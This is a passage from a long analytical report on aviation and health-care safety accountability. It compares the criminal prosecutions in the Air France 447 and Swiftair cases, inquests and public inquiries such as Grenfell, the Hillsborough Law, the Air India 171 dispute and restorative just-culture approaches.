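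The safety report and the verdict are hard to reconcile on the regulator's role. The court held that by rating the failure only "major", Airbus had left the EU's aviation safety agency unable to order corrective action and had prevented the grounding of the aircraft. But the safety investigators had found that the agency analysed the icing events itself, confirmed the severity rating and decided not to make new probes compulsory. The agency may have relied too heavily on what Airbus told it, but it shared the judgement for which the court convicted Airbus, and it was not on trial. According to press reports, the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". A safety investigator would have little reason to write that, because it discourages people from asking what the regulator should do differently.

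### Whether the trials changed anything in safety

Reuters reported in 2023 that the disaster had led to changes in regulations, pilot training and the use of airspeed sensors. These changes came before the conviction, so it cannot have caused them. Analysts told Reuters in 2026 that the verdict was unlikely to alter regulators' view of the crash.

The long criminal case may have affected safety in less visible ways. Engineers at another manufacturer may now rate a doubtful failure one category higher because they remember what happened to Airbus. Nobody seems to have looked for such an effect, and it would take some years to appear.

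The verdict could also do some harm. The court faulted Airbus for not having introduced the stall recovery procedure before the accident, which suggests that the procedure came in afterwards. If manufacturers expect courts to treat later improvements as evidence that they should have acted sooner, they have a reason to delay improvements while a case is open. EU law partly addresses this problem by providing that a safety recommendation never creates a presumption of blame, but that rule does not cover improvements a company makes without a recommendation from investigators.

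### Swiftair's conviction

Four months after the Air France verdict, a lower court in Paris convicted another airline, the Spanish company Swiftair, of involuntary manslaughter. An MD-83 airliner that Air Algérie had chartered from Swiftair crashed in northern Mali on 24 July 2014, killing all 116 people on board, 54 of them French. The court convicted Swiftair on 28 September 2026 and imposed the maximum fine of €225,000, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026), a report from Radio France Internationale. The judges held that negligence in crew training had certainly contributed to the accident.

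The crew did not react properly to a problem in flight, and the court, much like the appeal court in the Air France case, traced this back to what their employer had failed to teach them. Suzanne Aillot, vice-president of a families' association, complained that Swiftair had tried to shift responsibility to the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing.

Spanish judges had dismissed a case over the same crash. ch-aviation's *Spain's Swiftair faces backlash from AH5017 crash victims* reports that Swiftair's lawyers argued that the French prosecution had ignored this, and that they repeatedly asked the French courts to refer the question of whether France could try the company to the EU's Court of Justice. The two countries may have had different evidence or applied different rules. Either way, an airline's criminal liability for a crash can depend on its passengers' nationalities, since French courts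 presumably took an interest in a Spanish airline's accident in Mali because some of the victims were French.

### Controllers and administrators

Prosecutions of individuals have been more severe, and professional bodies have objected to them much more strongly. In October 2001 an airliner taking off from Linate airport in Milan hit a small jet that had strayed onto the runway in fog, and 118 people died. In 2004 an Italian court gave long prison sentences to a controller and three administrators. Flight International wrote in an editorial that the severity of the sentences "smacked of scapegoating" and taught people in the industry to avoid attention instead of making improvements. It also warned that controllers might leave the profession when Europe was already short of them. An appeal court acquitted some of the accused in 2006, and Italy's highest court gave the final ruling in 2008.

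The editorial's word "scapegoating" describes the controller's treatment better than the administrators'. Prosecutors who charge only the last person to make a mistake leave out everyone who designed that person's working conditions. The Italian prosecutors at least tried to avoid this by charging administrators too. Flight International accepted that nobody was asking for protection from gross negligence, so its objection was to what the court counted as gross negligence and how harshly the court punished it.

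Controllers in Switzerland, like those at Schiphol, have faced trial over incidents in which nobody was hurt. Article 237 of the Swiss Penal Code allows up to three years in prison for endangering people's lives in public traffic, even through negligence. *Just culture? Not here* (2019), a legal commentary, describes three convictions of controllers between April 2018 and March 2019 for incidents that caused no injury or damage. One of the incidents happened in March 2011 and another in August 2012.

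The commentary also describes a prosecution that began in 2014 and ended without a conviction. A controller had cleared two aircraft to take off on intersecting runways, and the crew of the second abandoned their takeoff. The controller promptly reported the incident, and the employer took no disciplinary action. The incident also dates from March 2011, so it may be the same one that led to a conviction at a later stage. Controllers' associations in several countries condemned the prosecutions, as did a European pilots' association and skyguide, the controllers' employer.

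In one respect Swiss law is closer to just culture than French law is, because the Swiss offence does not depend on whether harm followed. Both Reason and Marx wanted people to judge conduct without regard to how much harm it caused, and a prosecutor who charges controllers only after a fatal collision is punishing them partly for bad luck. But the Swiss offence makes ordinary negligence a crime even when everyone lands safely, and safety agencies depend most on people to report events of that kind. A controller who can go to prison over a near miss has a strong reason not to report it.

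### Why American prosecutors rarely bring charges

In September 2026, an Amazon Air cargo jet ran off the end of a runway at Miami, hit two vehicles and killed five people. Both pilots survived with minor injuries. The cockpit voice recorder captured one of them expressing concern about the aircraft's excessive speed while alarms sounded, but they continued the landing. Skores reported in the CNN article *Can pilots be criminally charged after a plane crash?* that analysts nevertheless thought criminal charges were unlikely.

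One reason is the legal threshold. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation told Skores that federal prosecutors would have to consider whether there was gross negligence, recklessness or disregard for human life. The French offence of involuntary manslaughter covers deaths caused by clumsiness, inattention or ordinary negligence, so a French prosecutor would need to prove much less about the Miami pilots' state of mind. Even under the American standard, the recording might help a prosecutor, because someone who hears a warning about speed and lands anyway is at least aware of a risk. A defence lawyer would reply that the pilots had only seconds to decide, in a noisy cockpit.

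American procedure also makes charges less likely. Shahidi said that some countries, unlike the United States, automatically open a criminal investigation alongside the safety investigation, even after a minor incident. Prosecutors in those countries already have a file and must decide whether to close it, while in the United States somebody has to decide that a crash looks criminal before prosecutors start collecting evidence.

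Most American pilots whom investigators fault never face charges. In 2006 the crew of Comair Flight 5191 took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed into trees beyond its end. Forty-nine people died, and only the first officer survived. The National Transportation Safety Board found that he and the captain had failed to make sure they were on the right runway, but prosecutors did not charge him.

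Although prosecution is rare, people still seek to hold the pilots or the companies responsible. By early October, lawyers for the family of Julio Pineda, one of the Miami victims, were blaming the pilots, Amazon and 21 Air, the airline that flew the jet. Chu (2026), in *Amazon crash attorneys say pilot pairing may have been key flaw*, reports that they criticized the pairing of the two pilots and the companies' policies and scheduling. Their claims followed safety investigators' preliminary findings that the jet was going too fast and that the crew had not deployed key braking systems. French courts convicted Air France and Swiftair for organizational failings of the kind the lawyers criticized, but in the United States such failings are much more likely to lead to a settlement or a damages award.

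### The case for prosecution

Compensation does not give bereaved families everything they want. After the 2023 acquittal, the Air France families could still bring civil claims, and some had already settled. Their lawyer, Alain Jakubowicz, said they had been waiting for the word "guilty". A safety report cannot find anyone guilty, and a settlement usually comes without any admission. If public condemnation of a serious wrong has value in itself, criminal courts are the main institution that can provide it. The families persisted for 17 years, which is good evidence that they valued such condemnation.

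Condemnation by a court may also discourage revenge. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Somebody later murdered the Swiss controller who had been in sole charge of that airspace, and police suspected a bereaved relative. This case doesn't prove that a trial would have prevented the murder, but bereaved families can still blame individuals when an official inquiry does not.

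A simpler argument for prosecution is equality before the law. A lorry driver who kills someone through carelessness may go to court, and it is not obvious why an airline or a pilot should be exempt. Flight International opposed the Linate sentences but agreed that controllers were "quite properly" subject to the same justice as other citizens. Defenders of just culture can answer that, in return for leniency, aviation staff file reports that prevent later accidents. That answer justifies leniency only to the extent that the reports depend on it, and the evidence that they do is patchy. It also does not explain why lorry drivers should not be offered leniency on the same terms.

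Deterrence is the strongest argument for prosecuting companies. Airbus employees had time to discuss in meetings how to rate the loss of airspeed readings, consult incident reports and change their minds. People who have time to deliberate can take the threat of punishment into account.

The small size of the French fine makes this argument much weaker in practice. Each company was fined €225,000, which is less than €1,000 for each person who died on Flight 447 and, according to Reuters, a few minutes of either company's revenue. If an airline's managers believe that cancelling a training course has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a fatal crash and a conviction, the fine adds €225 to the expected cost of cancelling it. After a crash, the airline would also lose an aircraft and many customers and pay a great deal of compensation, so the fine would hardly influence a manager who was not already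 deterred by those losses.

A conviction may deter companies in other ways. Airbus and Air France have defended themselves in two trials of about eight or nine weeks each, and are now preparing to go before another court. Their lawyers have almost certainly cost them more than the fines. This suggests that the companies care about being found guilty, probably because of their reputations. It does not show that the prospect of a conviction would have made them act sooner in 2008.

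### The case against prosecution

The threat of prison adds little to a pilot's reasons for flying carefully. The crew of Flight 447 had their own lives at stake and still did not recognize the stall. Fear of a manslaughter charge would probably not have helped them. This argument is weaker for controllers and engineers, who do not share the passengers' danger. It is weaker still for deliberate shortcuts, which people can choose not to take.

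Prosecution may also silence witnesses, as it did after the Bellingham pipeline explosion and probably did at Schiphol. When a company is the defendant, its lawyers have reason to control what employees write and say about the accident, and the company has reason to defend a design or training syllabus that its own engineers would like to change. Reuters described "bitter divisions" at the Paris trial between the airline and the planemaker over the cause of the crash. The two companies spent weeks in court arguing over whose fault it was, although they need to share information about icing.

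The most obvious drawback is delay. The appeal court gave its verdict on Flight 447 almost 17 years after the crash. The Mali families waited 12 years, and at least one Swiss controller waited more than seven after an incident that hurt nobody. The industry learns little from a penalty that comes so late, since the people who made the decisions have often retired and the aircraft may be obsolete. Delay is also hard on families. Danièle Lamy, who lost her son and leads the Air France families' association, called the companies' latest appeal "procedural harassment".

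The Air France case raises a related problem of fair warning. Investigating judges thought there was no case, but a higher court disagreed. Prosecutors then advised against conviction and the trial court acquitted, but on appeal prosecutors asked for the maximum fine and the court convicted. All of them had much the same facts. If French lawyers cannot agree after many years whether the companies' conduct was criminal, the companies could hardly have known beforehand. This uncertainty may lead cautious companies to spend too much on avoiding blame, while careless ones assume they will escape punishment.

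### When the accused is a company

Convicting Air France did not send a pilot to prison, and a company cannot be frightened in the way a mechanic can. SNPL, the main French airline pilots' union, welcomed the verdict in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), and pilots' unions had helped to get the case to trial. Lamy said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. In Switzerland, by contrast, professional associations united against the prosecution of controllers. The unions have an obvious interest in both positions, but reporting depends on how their members feel. A trial that moves blame from a dead crew to their employer seems unlikely to discourage other pilots from reporting mistakes, and might even encourage them.

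A trial of a company can also examine more of an accident's causes. The Shoreham trial concentrated on what one pilot did because he was the only defendant. In Paris, the defendants were an airline and a manufacturer, so the court had to consider training, cockpit displays and the handling of incident reports. Prosecution narrows an inquiry to what the accused did, which may include more than the last human error. This is why the Paris court gave less attention to the regulator's conduct in its verdict.

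Prosecuting companies can discourage safety reporting. Air France's crews had filed reports about icing, and the court treated the airline's poor response to them as a crime. A cynical manager might conclude that it is safer not to receive such reports, because a company cannot ignore a warning it never had. The court partly countered this reasoning by also blaming Air France for failing to set up a working system for learning from its crews' experience, and European law now requires airlines to collect reports. A manager would do better to conclude that collecting reports without acting on them endangers both passengers and the company. But people still have an incentive to keep awkward information out of writing, and it may be strongest for the engineers and safety staff who know the most.

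Charging executives would threaten the people who make the decisions more directly than charging the company. Airways reports that some Brazilian families were disappointed that no executive had faced charges over Flight 447. A fine falls on shareholders, many of whom may have bought their shares long after the accident, while a manager who ignored a warning loses nothing. But an executive who fears prison has the same reasons to stay silent as a controller, and a decision such as how to rate a failure often involves so many people that prosecutors would struggle to pick the right one to charge. It is reasonable to charge executives who knowingly suppressed a warning. For mistaken engineering judgements that a regulator accepted, charging only the company does less to discourage people from sharing information.

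Figures that might settle some of these arguments are hard to find. Skores gives no number for how often American pilots face charges, and well-known trials are a poor guide to the rate because accidents that are not prosecuted attract little attention. IATA already keeps a list of accidents for its count of missing safety reports. Researchers could record whether each accident on that list led to a criminal investigation, a charge and a verdict, counting each separately because many investigations may close without a charge.

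There is even less evidence on whether punishment makes people more careful, and what exists concerns individual staff, not companies. Examining what companies do would be more useful than comparing crash rates in France and the United States, because fatal airline accidents are so rare in both countries that chance would hide any modest effect. If the French convictions deter negligence, airlines should start responding faster to their crews' reports, and manufacturers should become more willing to give a doubtful failure a more serious rating.

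## Public inquiries, inquests and the demand for answers

When prosecutors bring no charges, bereaved families may still want a public explanation of how their relatives died. In England and Wales a coroner must investigate any death that seems unnatural, and after a disaster the government may also set up a public inquiry. Both processes overlap with safety investigations more than criminal trials do, because they also look for causes and ways to prevent more deaths. They differ from safety investigations mainly in how they get their evidence.

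The table compares British procedures. The High Court judgment in *Mid and West Wales Fire & Rescue Service v Acting Senior Coroner* (Eyre, 2023) sets out the rules for inquests and marine accident investigations. The marine rules closely resemble those for air and rail. The Inquiries Act 2005 and its procedural rules govern most large public inquiries.

| | Safety investigation | Inquest | Public inquiry |
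| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where witnesses speak | In private interviews | At a public hearing | Usually at a public hearing |
| Whether the public learns their names | No | Usually | Usually |
| Who questions them | Investigators | The coroner, and anyone with a recognised interest, such as the family or the operator | Mainly the inquiry's own lawyers; others need permission |
| How people answer criticism | They comment on a draft report | They question the witnesses | They receive a warning before publication |
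| What the findings may do | Identify causes, even if readers infer blame | Attribute fault, without appearing to decide liability | Criticise named people, without deciding liability |

Public inquiries, inquests and safety investigations can all compel witnesses to attend. But safety investigators get candid answers largely by promising privacy, while an inquest tests answers by letting people who doubt them ask questions. It is hard to use the same interview for both, because a jury needs to know who made a statement to judge how far to trust it.

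### The Norfolk helicopter recording

In March 2014 a helicopter crashed in Norfolk, killing four men, and the AAIB published its report in October 2015. In the weeks before the inquest, the coroner ordered the AAIB to give her the cockpit voice and flight data recorder or a transcript. The AAIB did not comply, and she twice fined its chief inspector £100, according to UK Inquest Law Blog's *There is no public interest in having unnecessary duplication of Investigations*.

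The Transport Secretary challenged the coroner in the High Court. New Law Journal's *Coroner* (2016) reports that the judges quashed her orders and the fines, and held that only the High Court could make the AAIB release the recording. They held that coroners' general power to demand documents, which dates from a 2009 Act, did not override the specific laws on air accident investigation.

The judges also considered whether the coroner should have investigated the cause of the crash at all. Lord Thomas, then the Lord Chief Justice, said that a coroner should not reinvestigate an air accident unless there is credible evidence that the AAIB's investigation was "incomplete, flawed or deficient". Without such evidence, the coroner should treat the AAIB's findings as the evidence of what caused the crash, perhaps with a short explanation from an inspector. His reasons were that the AAIB has more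 expertise in air crashes than a coroner does, and that successive inquiries into the same question waste a great deal of money.

Whether the rule covers a report depends on the investigator's independence. According to the UK Inquest Law Blog, it would probably cover rail accident reports and police reports on road deaths, but not a report that a hospital commissions on its own mistakes.

In 2022 the High Court held that a coroner must have credible evidence that a safety investigation was flawed before asking for its protected records, and cannot ask for them in order to look for a flaw. The Shoreham coroner had wanted the cockpit film to find out whether the AAIB's investigation was incomplete. She relied on a paper suggesting that a lack of oxygen to the brain might have impaired the pilot. Its writer was a friend of the pilot and a specialist in children's cancer. The ruling prevents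 speculative requests, but it also makes a real flaw harder to prove, because the best evidence of it may be in records that the challenger cannot see.

### When a jury must accept the safety report

Joshua Gardener, a young firefighter, died in September 2019 when two fire service boats collided during training in Wales. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch concluded that neither crew had kept an effective lookout. It also criticised the fire service, partly because the crews had not met the service's planning requirements and its boat procedures were out of date. The fire service accepted the findings about the collision but wanted to challenge those about its systems in front of the inquest jury.

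Eyre rejected this. In his view, a coroner must decide whether the investigation as a whole was sound. If it was, the jury must accept all its relevant conclusions. If there is credible evidence that it was not, the coroner must start again and use none of them. He allowed a possible exception for an investigation that divides into separate parts. He thought this approach fair because the fire service had already been able to comment on the draft report. Partial challenges would also leave the jury judging a conclusion without knowing who had supplied the evidence for it, since investigators must keep their witnesses' names secret. The dispute had already delayed the inquest for Gardener's mother, who had waited almost four years.

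These are good reasons to avoid a second full investigation. But Eyre acknowledged that a sound investigation can still reach a wrong conclusion, and under his approach a jury may have to accept that conclusion. This is in tension with the no-blame rule, as the Shoreham inquest was, because a report that avoids assigning fault becomes conclusive evidence in a hearing that may assign it.

It also gives organizations a reason to use the safety investigation to defend themselves. In the Shoreham case, the High Court accepted evidence that wider disclosure of protected records would lead witnesses to consult their employers, and employers to consult lawyers, before talking to the AAIB. This had already happened in some investigations. Making the final report conclusive could have a similar effect.

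Families can also lose out. On 9 November 2016 a tram in Croydon, south London, took a bend at about 73 kilometres an hour, where the limit was 20, and overturned, killing seven passengers. The coroner, Ormond-Walshe (2021), describes her plan for the inquests in *Ruling on Further Evidence*. The jury would first hear inspectors from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch and the police, and she would then decide whether it needed to hear anyone else. The driver was not fit to attend, so her counsel would read out his evidence.

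The families' lawyers first agreed to the plan and later called it flawed. Under an agreement between coroners and the accident investigation branches, inspectors at an inquest explain their factual findings but give no opinions, in case they seem to assign blame. The families therefore had to show that the investigation was flawed by questioning inspectors who could not discuss this. They had their own expert on the causes of the crash, but their lawyers complained that they could not put his views to the inspectors, who were not allowed to answer as experts.

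Ormond-Walshe kept to her plan but added one witness, a former chief engineer of the tram network, whose statement raised an issue the investigators had not known about when they wrote their report. This is a sensible way to apply the Norfolk rule. New facts are a much better reason to reopen a question than a second expert's disagreement, and an inspector can respond to them without giving an opinion on blame.

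### The Grenfell undertaking

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The police opened a criminal investigation, and the government set up a public inquiry. In early 2020, soon after the inquiry began its second phase, which examined how the building came to be so dangerous, many witnesses threatened to stay silent. According to the BBC's *Grenfell Tower fire*, lawyers for those involved in refurbishing the block had asked for a guarantee about spoken evidence. The chairman of a British public inquiry can order witnesses to attend, but they can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them.

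Hearings stopped for several weeks while the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, considered the request. In February 2020 she gave an undertaking, a formal promise that prosecutors would not use what individuals said at the hearings in a prosecution against them, according to the Attorney General's Office's *Factsheet on the Attorney General's undertaking to The Grenfell Tower Inquiry*. Local Government Lawyer's *Attorney General gives undertaking to Grenfell Tower Inquiry on oral evidence* adds that prosecutors also could not use this evidence to decide whether to charge those individuals.

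Suppose an architect admitted at the inquiry that he had never checked whether a cladding panel could burn. Under the undertaking, prosecutors could not use that admission against him, but they could use it against his firm. They could also still charge him and use an email in which the supplier had told him the panel was combustible, because the undertaking did not cover documents. Nor did it protect him from civil claims or from action by his employer or professional body, and he had to make the admission in public.

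The Attorney General later extended the undertaking to companies, which could then no longer refuse to answer questions on the ground of self-incrimination (Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General extends undertaking for Grenfell Tower Inquiry*). Documents remained available to prosecutors, and she concluded that the extension would not jeopardise the police investigation (Attorney General's Office, *Grenfell Undertaking Extension Factsheet*).

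The undertaking probably did little to hinder the police, because a building project leaves behind years of emails, drawings and test certificates. The same undertaking would hinder them much more after an accident in which the main evidence is one person's account of what they were thinking.

The length of the inquiry was a bigger problem for the criminal case. The inquiry published its final report in September 2024, more than seven years after the fire. In May 2024, the Metropolitan Police had said that detectives would need 12 to 18 months to go through the report, and that prosecutors were unlikely to decide on charges before the end of 2026. The families therefore got a public account of the fire years before they could expect a trial. Witnesses' memories had nine years to fade, and anyone under suspicion had to wait as long to learn whether they would be charged.

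### The Hillsborough Law

Unlike the Grenfell undertaking, which made it safer to speak, the Hillsborough Law, a bill before the British Parliament, would make it riskier for officials to stay silent. In 1989 a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield caused the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, recalls that an independent inquiry found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans.

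The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would impose a duty of candour on public authorities and officials. They would have to volunteer information to inquiries and help them promptly, without favouring their own position, according to *Public Office Bill*, a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE. The head of a public body would have to take all reasonable steps to ensure it complied. Failing to comply would sometimes be a crime, for example if the person meant to impede the inquiry, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. The duty would start as soon as an official had reason to believe that information would be relevant. *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour?* (Somers-Joce, 2025) notes that this is earlier than under most comparable duties.

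The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a dispute over how it would apply to the intelligence services. Lawless expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks, but it had not become law by early December. In late October, PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) called for closer examination of the bill. ExecProsec's *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, a petition to bring MPs and peers under the duty, gives 7 December as the date of a vote on that question.

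The duty applies to public inquiries and coroners' investigations, and ministers could extend it to other kinds of investigation, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill and its implications for public sector transparency*. An interview with an AAIB inspector therefore seems to fall outside the duty, unless ministers add AAIB investigations.

It is less certain what would happen to the inspector's notes. The AAIB is part of the Department for Transport, so a coroner might argue that its inspectors have a duty to volunteer them. The version of the UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* that went to the Lords has a clause on "protected information", and whether the duty covers the notes depends on how that clause fits with existing bans on disclosure. The Norfolk judgment suggests that the bans would survive unless Parliament clearly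 overrode them, because the High Court refused to let a general power to demand documents displace the specific protection of accident records. The same question applies to HSSIB's safe space for health care staff. Parliament could remove the doubt by explicitly exempting safety investigators' records.

Just culture offers people protection on the assumption that they stay silent out of fear, whereas the bill is based on the assumption that officials will protect themselves or their institution unless silence has worse consequences for them than speaking. Each assumption fits some cases. The Hillsborough cover-up involved a whole police force and an event with thousands of witnesses, so the people responsible had reason to fear discovery. A criminal penalty might have made junior officers refuse to take part. But, as with a duty to report, the penalty would hardly affect a nurse who alone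 knows that she gave the wrong dose. It might even make things worse, because once she had misled a coroner she could not correct her account without admitting to a crime.

### The dispute over Air India 171

Public hearings appeal most to people who do not trust the safety investigators. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad for London, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. A month later India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, part of the civil aviation ministry, published a preliminary report. It found that the fuel control switches had moved to cut-off and that the engines had lost power. The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) recounts that the engines began to restart, but the aircraft was already too low.

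The preliminary report also paraphrased a brief exchange from the cockpit recording, in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other replied that he had not. The bureau did not identify the speakers or explain how the switches had moved. Many people inferred that one of the pilots had crashed the aircraft deliberately. Publishing so little of the recording may have been the bureau's worst option, because the paraphrase made people suspect the pilots without letting anyone check the suspicion. Leaving the exchange out until the final report would have been fairer to the pilots.

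Outlook India's *Why Indian Pilots are Challenging the AI-171 Investigation* reports that the Federation of Indian Pilots objected that the bureau had focused unfairly on pilot error, left gaps in its technical analysis and been slow to question the only survivor. Bilkul Online's *'They do not fly to kill people'* (2026) reports that the federation called for a judicial inquiry in June 2026. The federation also opposed releasing an interim report, although Annex 13 required an interim statement on the first anniversary.

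The dispute had also reached India's Supreme Court. *Air India Crash* (Jain, 2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 the bureau told the judges it had run four simulations and would deliver the final report in a sealed envelope by October. The court called on the government to let the federation submit material. The federation then asked to meet the lead investigator to discuss the simulator tests, the flight data and the assumptions about what the crew did, according to *AI-171 crash probe* (IANS, 2026).

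In September the federation heard that the ministry might have an independent committee examine the draft report, and asked for a seat on the committee, according to IANS's *Pilots' body seeks role in review of Air India AI171 crash report* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Federation of Indian Pilots seeks say on independent review of AI-171 crash* (2026) reports that the bureau was at an advanced stage of preparing the draft by 27 September. It is unclear whether the bureau met the October deadline.

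The federation represents pilots and has an interest in clearing them, so its criticisms don't show that the bureau was wrong. But the ministry that runs the bureau is also responsible for aviation policy, and people who distrust the bureau have little reason to trust a review committee appointed by the same ministry. Giving the federation a seat on the committee would let it check the technical work, but would also put an interested party among the reviewers. A sealed report may reassure the judges, but no one else would know what it contains.

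A judicial inquiry would probably discourage candour less in this case than after most accidents. Both pilots died, and much of the evidence comes from recorders and wreckage. But mechanics, managers and engineers who know about the aircraft are still alive, and they might say less to the bureau if they expected a judge to question them in public. The judge would also want the cockpit recording, which Annex 13 protects more strictly than any other record. If the recorders cannot show how the switches moved, a judge would have no better means of finding out than the bureau.

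### Running two inquiries into one accident

When an accident needs both a safety investigation and a public hearing, the simplest arrangement is to hold one after the other. According to JUSTICE's *When Things Go Wrong*, a coroner in England and Wales must suspend an inquest if a prosecuting agency requests it because of a potential criminal charge, or if the coroner learns that someone has been charged with homicide over the death. After the Croydon crash, the coroner opened the inquests within two weeks and adjourned them for the police investigation. Prosecutors decided against charges almost three years later, and the jury began hearing evidence in May 2021, four and a half years after the crash.

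Other proceedings should not delay the safety investigation, because people are still using the same trams or aircraft. Choosing the order of those proceedings means choosing who bears the delay. Holding the criminal trial first protects defendants from the publicity of an inquiry, but families may wait years for an explanation. At Grenfell, the inquiry came first and families waited for the trial.

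Sharing facts between inquiries shortens the wait for answers. Reusing wreckage, recorder data and test results doesn't discourage candour, so there is little reason to produce this evidence twice. Investigators' judgements about how well an organization was run are more open to dispute. Eyre would not let the fire service accept the facts and contest the judgements, and he was right that arguments over each finding can drag on. But a coroner could require the organization to identify a specific error in a page or two, then hear one independent expert on it. That would cost less than a fresh investigation, and the jury would not have to accept a conclusion that might be wrong. A higher court or new legislation would have to allow this.

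Testimony is the part of a safety investigation most worth keeping separate. Suppose a controller tells the AAIB in confidence that she was distracted before a collision. The coroner does not see that interview, but compels her to testify at a public hearing and questions her afresh, with the AAIB's radar analysis already in evidence. An undertaking like the one at Grenfell could stop prosecutors from using her answers against her, and if she works for a public body, she might face punishment under the Hillsborough Law for misleading the inquest.

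The drawback is that she may tell the coroner she was paying full attention. The inspector who interviewed her would know she had said otherwise earlier, but could not reveal this without a High Court order, which the court is very unlikely to give.

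## Accountability without punishment

Restorative justice asks people to answer to those they hurt and to help repair the damage, whereas trials and inquests make them answer to a court, usually years after the event. Sidney Dekker's later work on just culture centres on this approach. Most of the evidence on it comes from hospitals. Staff seem to cope better after an incident when their employer supports them, and the American hospitals studied did not face higher legal costs after they began admitting mistakes and offering compensation. Researchers know much less about whether families are better off or future patients are safer.

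### From rules and penalties to needs

Dekker argued in 2008 that who judges an act matters more than where the line lies. In the third edition of his book *Just Culture*, he asks what an organization could do besides judging. The opening chapter, *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, contrasts two sets of questions.

| Retributive | Restorative |
| --- | --- |
| Which rule did someone break? | Who was hurt, or could have been? |
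| Who broke it? | What do they need? |
| How serious was it, and what penalty fits? | Who has to meet those needs? |
| Which manager or authority decides? | How can the wider community help to learn from it? |

A retributive process would establish that the engineer who skipped the leak check broke a rule, and then determine how serious the violation was. A restorative process would start with the frightened passengers and crew, who need an explanation, and with passengers on the next night's flights, who need someone to do the check. The airline might then have to find a closer place to run engines, and the engineer would have to explain truthfully why her shift had stopped doing the check.

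Dekker describes retribution as a limited and proportionate response to an act, bound by procedure, and distinguishes it from revenge. He also counts schemes such as Marx's as "shades of retribution", because they still end in discipline for the worst category of conduct. But he wrote that an organization could mix retributive and restorative approaches. The fourth edition of his book is titled *Restorative Just Culture* (2025).

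Dekker and Hugh Breakey argued in a 2016 paper in the journal *Safety Science* that a just culture needs three kinds of justice:

- Substantive justice means that the rules themselves are fair and legitimate.
- Procedural justice means that there is a fair process for deciding whether someone broke a rule, with protections for the accused and a suitable person to decide.
- Restorative justice means restoring the standing of the person involved and healing the injuries and relationships of victims and the wider community.

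In the engineer's case, substantive justice concerns whether the airline can fairly demand both an hour's tow and a six o'clock departure on the same night. Procedural justice concerns who hears her case and whether she can appeal. The paper still allows sanctions, but only if they meet its conditions for legitimacy.

### After a fatal overdose

Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump to ten times the prescribed dose and the patient dies. The ward uses two pump models that display doses in different units. *Restorative Just Culture Checklist* (Dekker, 2024) sets out what each party needs and should contribute.

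| Party | Needs | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient or family | Information, access, restitution, reassurance about prevention | Their story, if they are willing to take part |
| Staff involved | Psychological first aid, compassion, a way back to work | The truth, remorse, help with learning |
| Organization | Information, support for change, a repaired reputation | Participation, offers of help, a search for faults in the system |
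| Community | Information and reassurance | Participation and openness to forgiveness |

The hospital should contact the patient's daughter the same day. A senior doctor tells her what the hospital knows and does not yet know, apologises, and names one person who will answer her questions. She can refuse further contact. Meanwhile, the hospital keeps the pump and the records for the safety investigation. The restorative process does not replace that investigation.

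The nurse needs help too. Dekker and many researchers call staff in this position "second victims", a disputed term that the daughter might well resent. The hospital gives the nurse someone to talk to and keeps him at work unless there is evidence that he endangers patients. He should be honest about his own part in the death, but someone should first explain to him who else might use what he says.

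*Healing after harm* (Wailling, Wilkinson and Marshall, 2020) describes a restorative approach as a voluntary process in which skilled facilitators help people speak truthfully about what happened, clarify who is accountable and agree on repairs. One method is to sit in a circle and pass round an object whose holder may speak. The first round builds some trust, and later rounds cover the harm, what people need because of it and how to prevent it from happening again. At least one participant should have the authority to change equipment such as pumps.

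The ground rules usually include confidentiality, but that is only a promise between the participants. The laws that protect safety investigators' files would not normally cover what a nurse tells a patient's daughter. Some places have laws protecting apologies and information that hospitals share with patients, though the protection varies. The facilitator should say at the start that personal stories will stay private but safety problems and agreed repairs will not, and that a court might still require someone to testify. A police investigation can delay this process as well, because the nurse's lawyer will probably tell him to wait.

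The repairs should be specific. The hospital might agree to withdraw one model of pump within three months, pay compensation and send the daughter the investigation report. The nurse might return under supervision and help to train others. Somebody then has to tell the daughter whether all this happened, or she will have described her father's death to the hospital and received only promises.

### Pressure to forgive

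Dekker's checklist includes a box for whether the parties are ready to forgive. Whoever fills it in for the hospital has an obvious interest in ticking "yes", and the daughter may feel that she is the last obstacle to everyone else's recovery. In *Is Restorative Justice a Panacea For Under Reporting?*, Long objects that the approach demands large sacrifices from people who have been harmed, and cites research in which victims said they forgave an offender only to avoid the embarrassment of refusing. Long promotes a rival approach to workplace safety, but the objection is strong.

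Dekker accepts in his guidance that some victims will not or cannot forgive, and that the parties may go their separate ways. Leaving forgiveness out of the aims is a better safeguard. Wailling and colleagues' definition requires truth, accountability and repair, but does not mention forgiveness. A process with those aims could succeed even if the daughter never wanted to see the nurse again.

She is also at a disadvantage in the meeting. The hospital has the records, the lawyers and experience of earlier cases, and it may be paying the facilitator. An independent facilitator, an advocate for the family and advice from their own lawyer before any settlement would help. So would keeping her right to sue or complain to a regulator, because a hospital has more reason to be honest with someone who can still do either.

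### The Mersey Care evaluation

In 2014 Mersey Care, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that provides community and mental health care in and around Liverpool, had an unusually high number of disciplinary cases. Over 18 months it replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone affected, froze suspensions unless there was evidence of a threat, and removed judgmental language from its policies. It also recruited staff as just culture "ambassadors", advertised its counselling service, and reviewed serious incidents within 72 hours instead of five working days.

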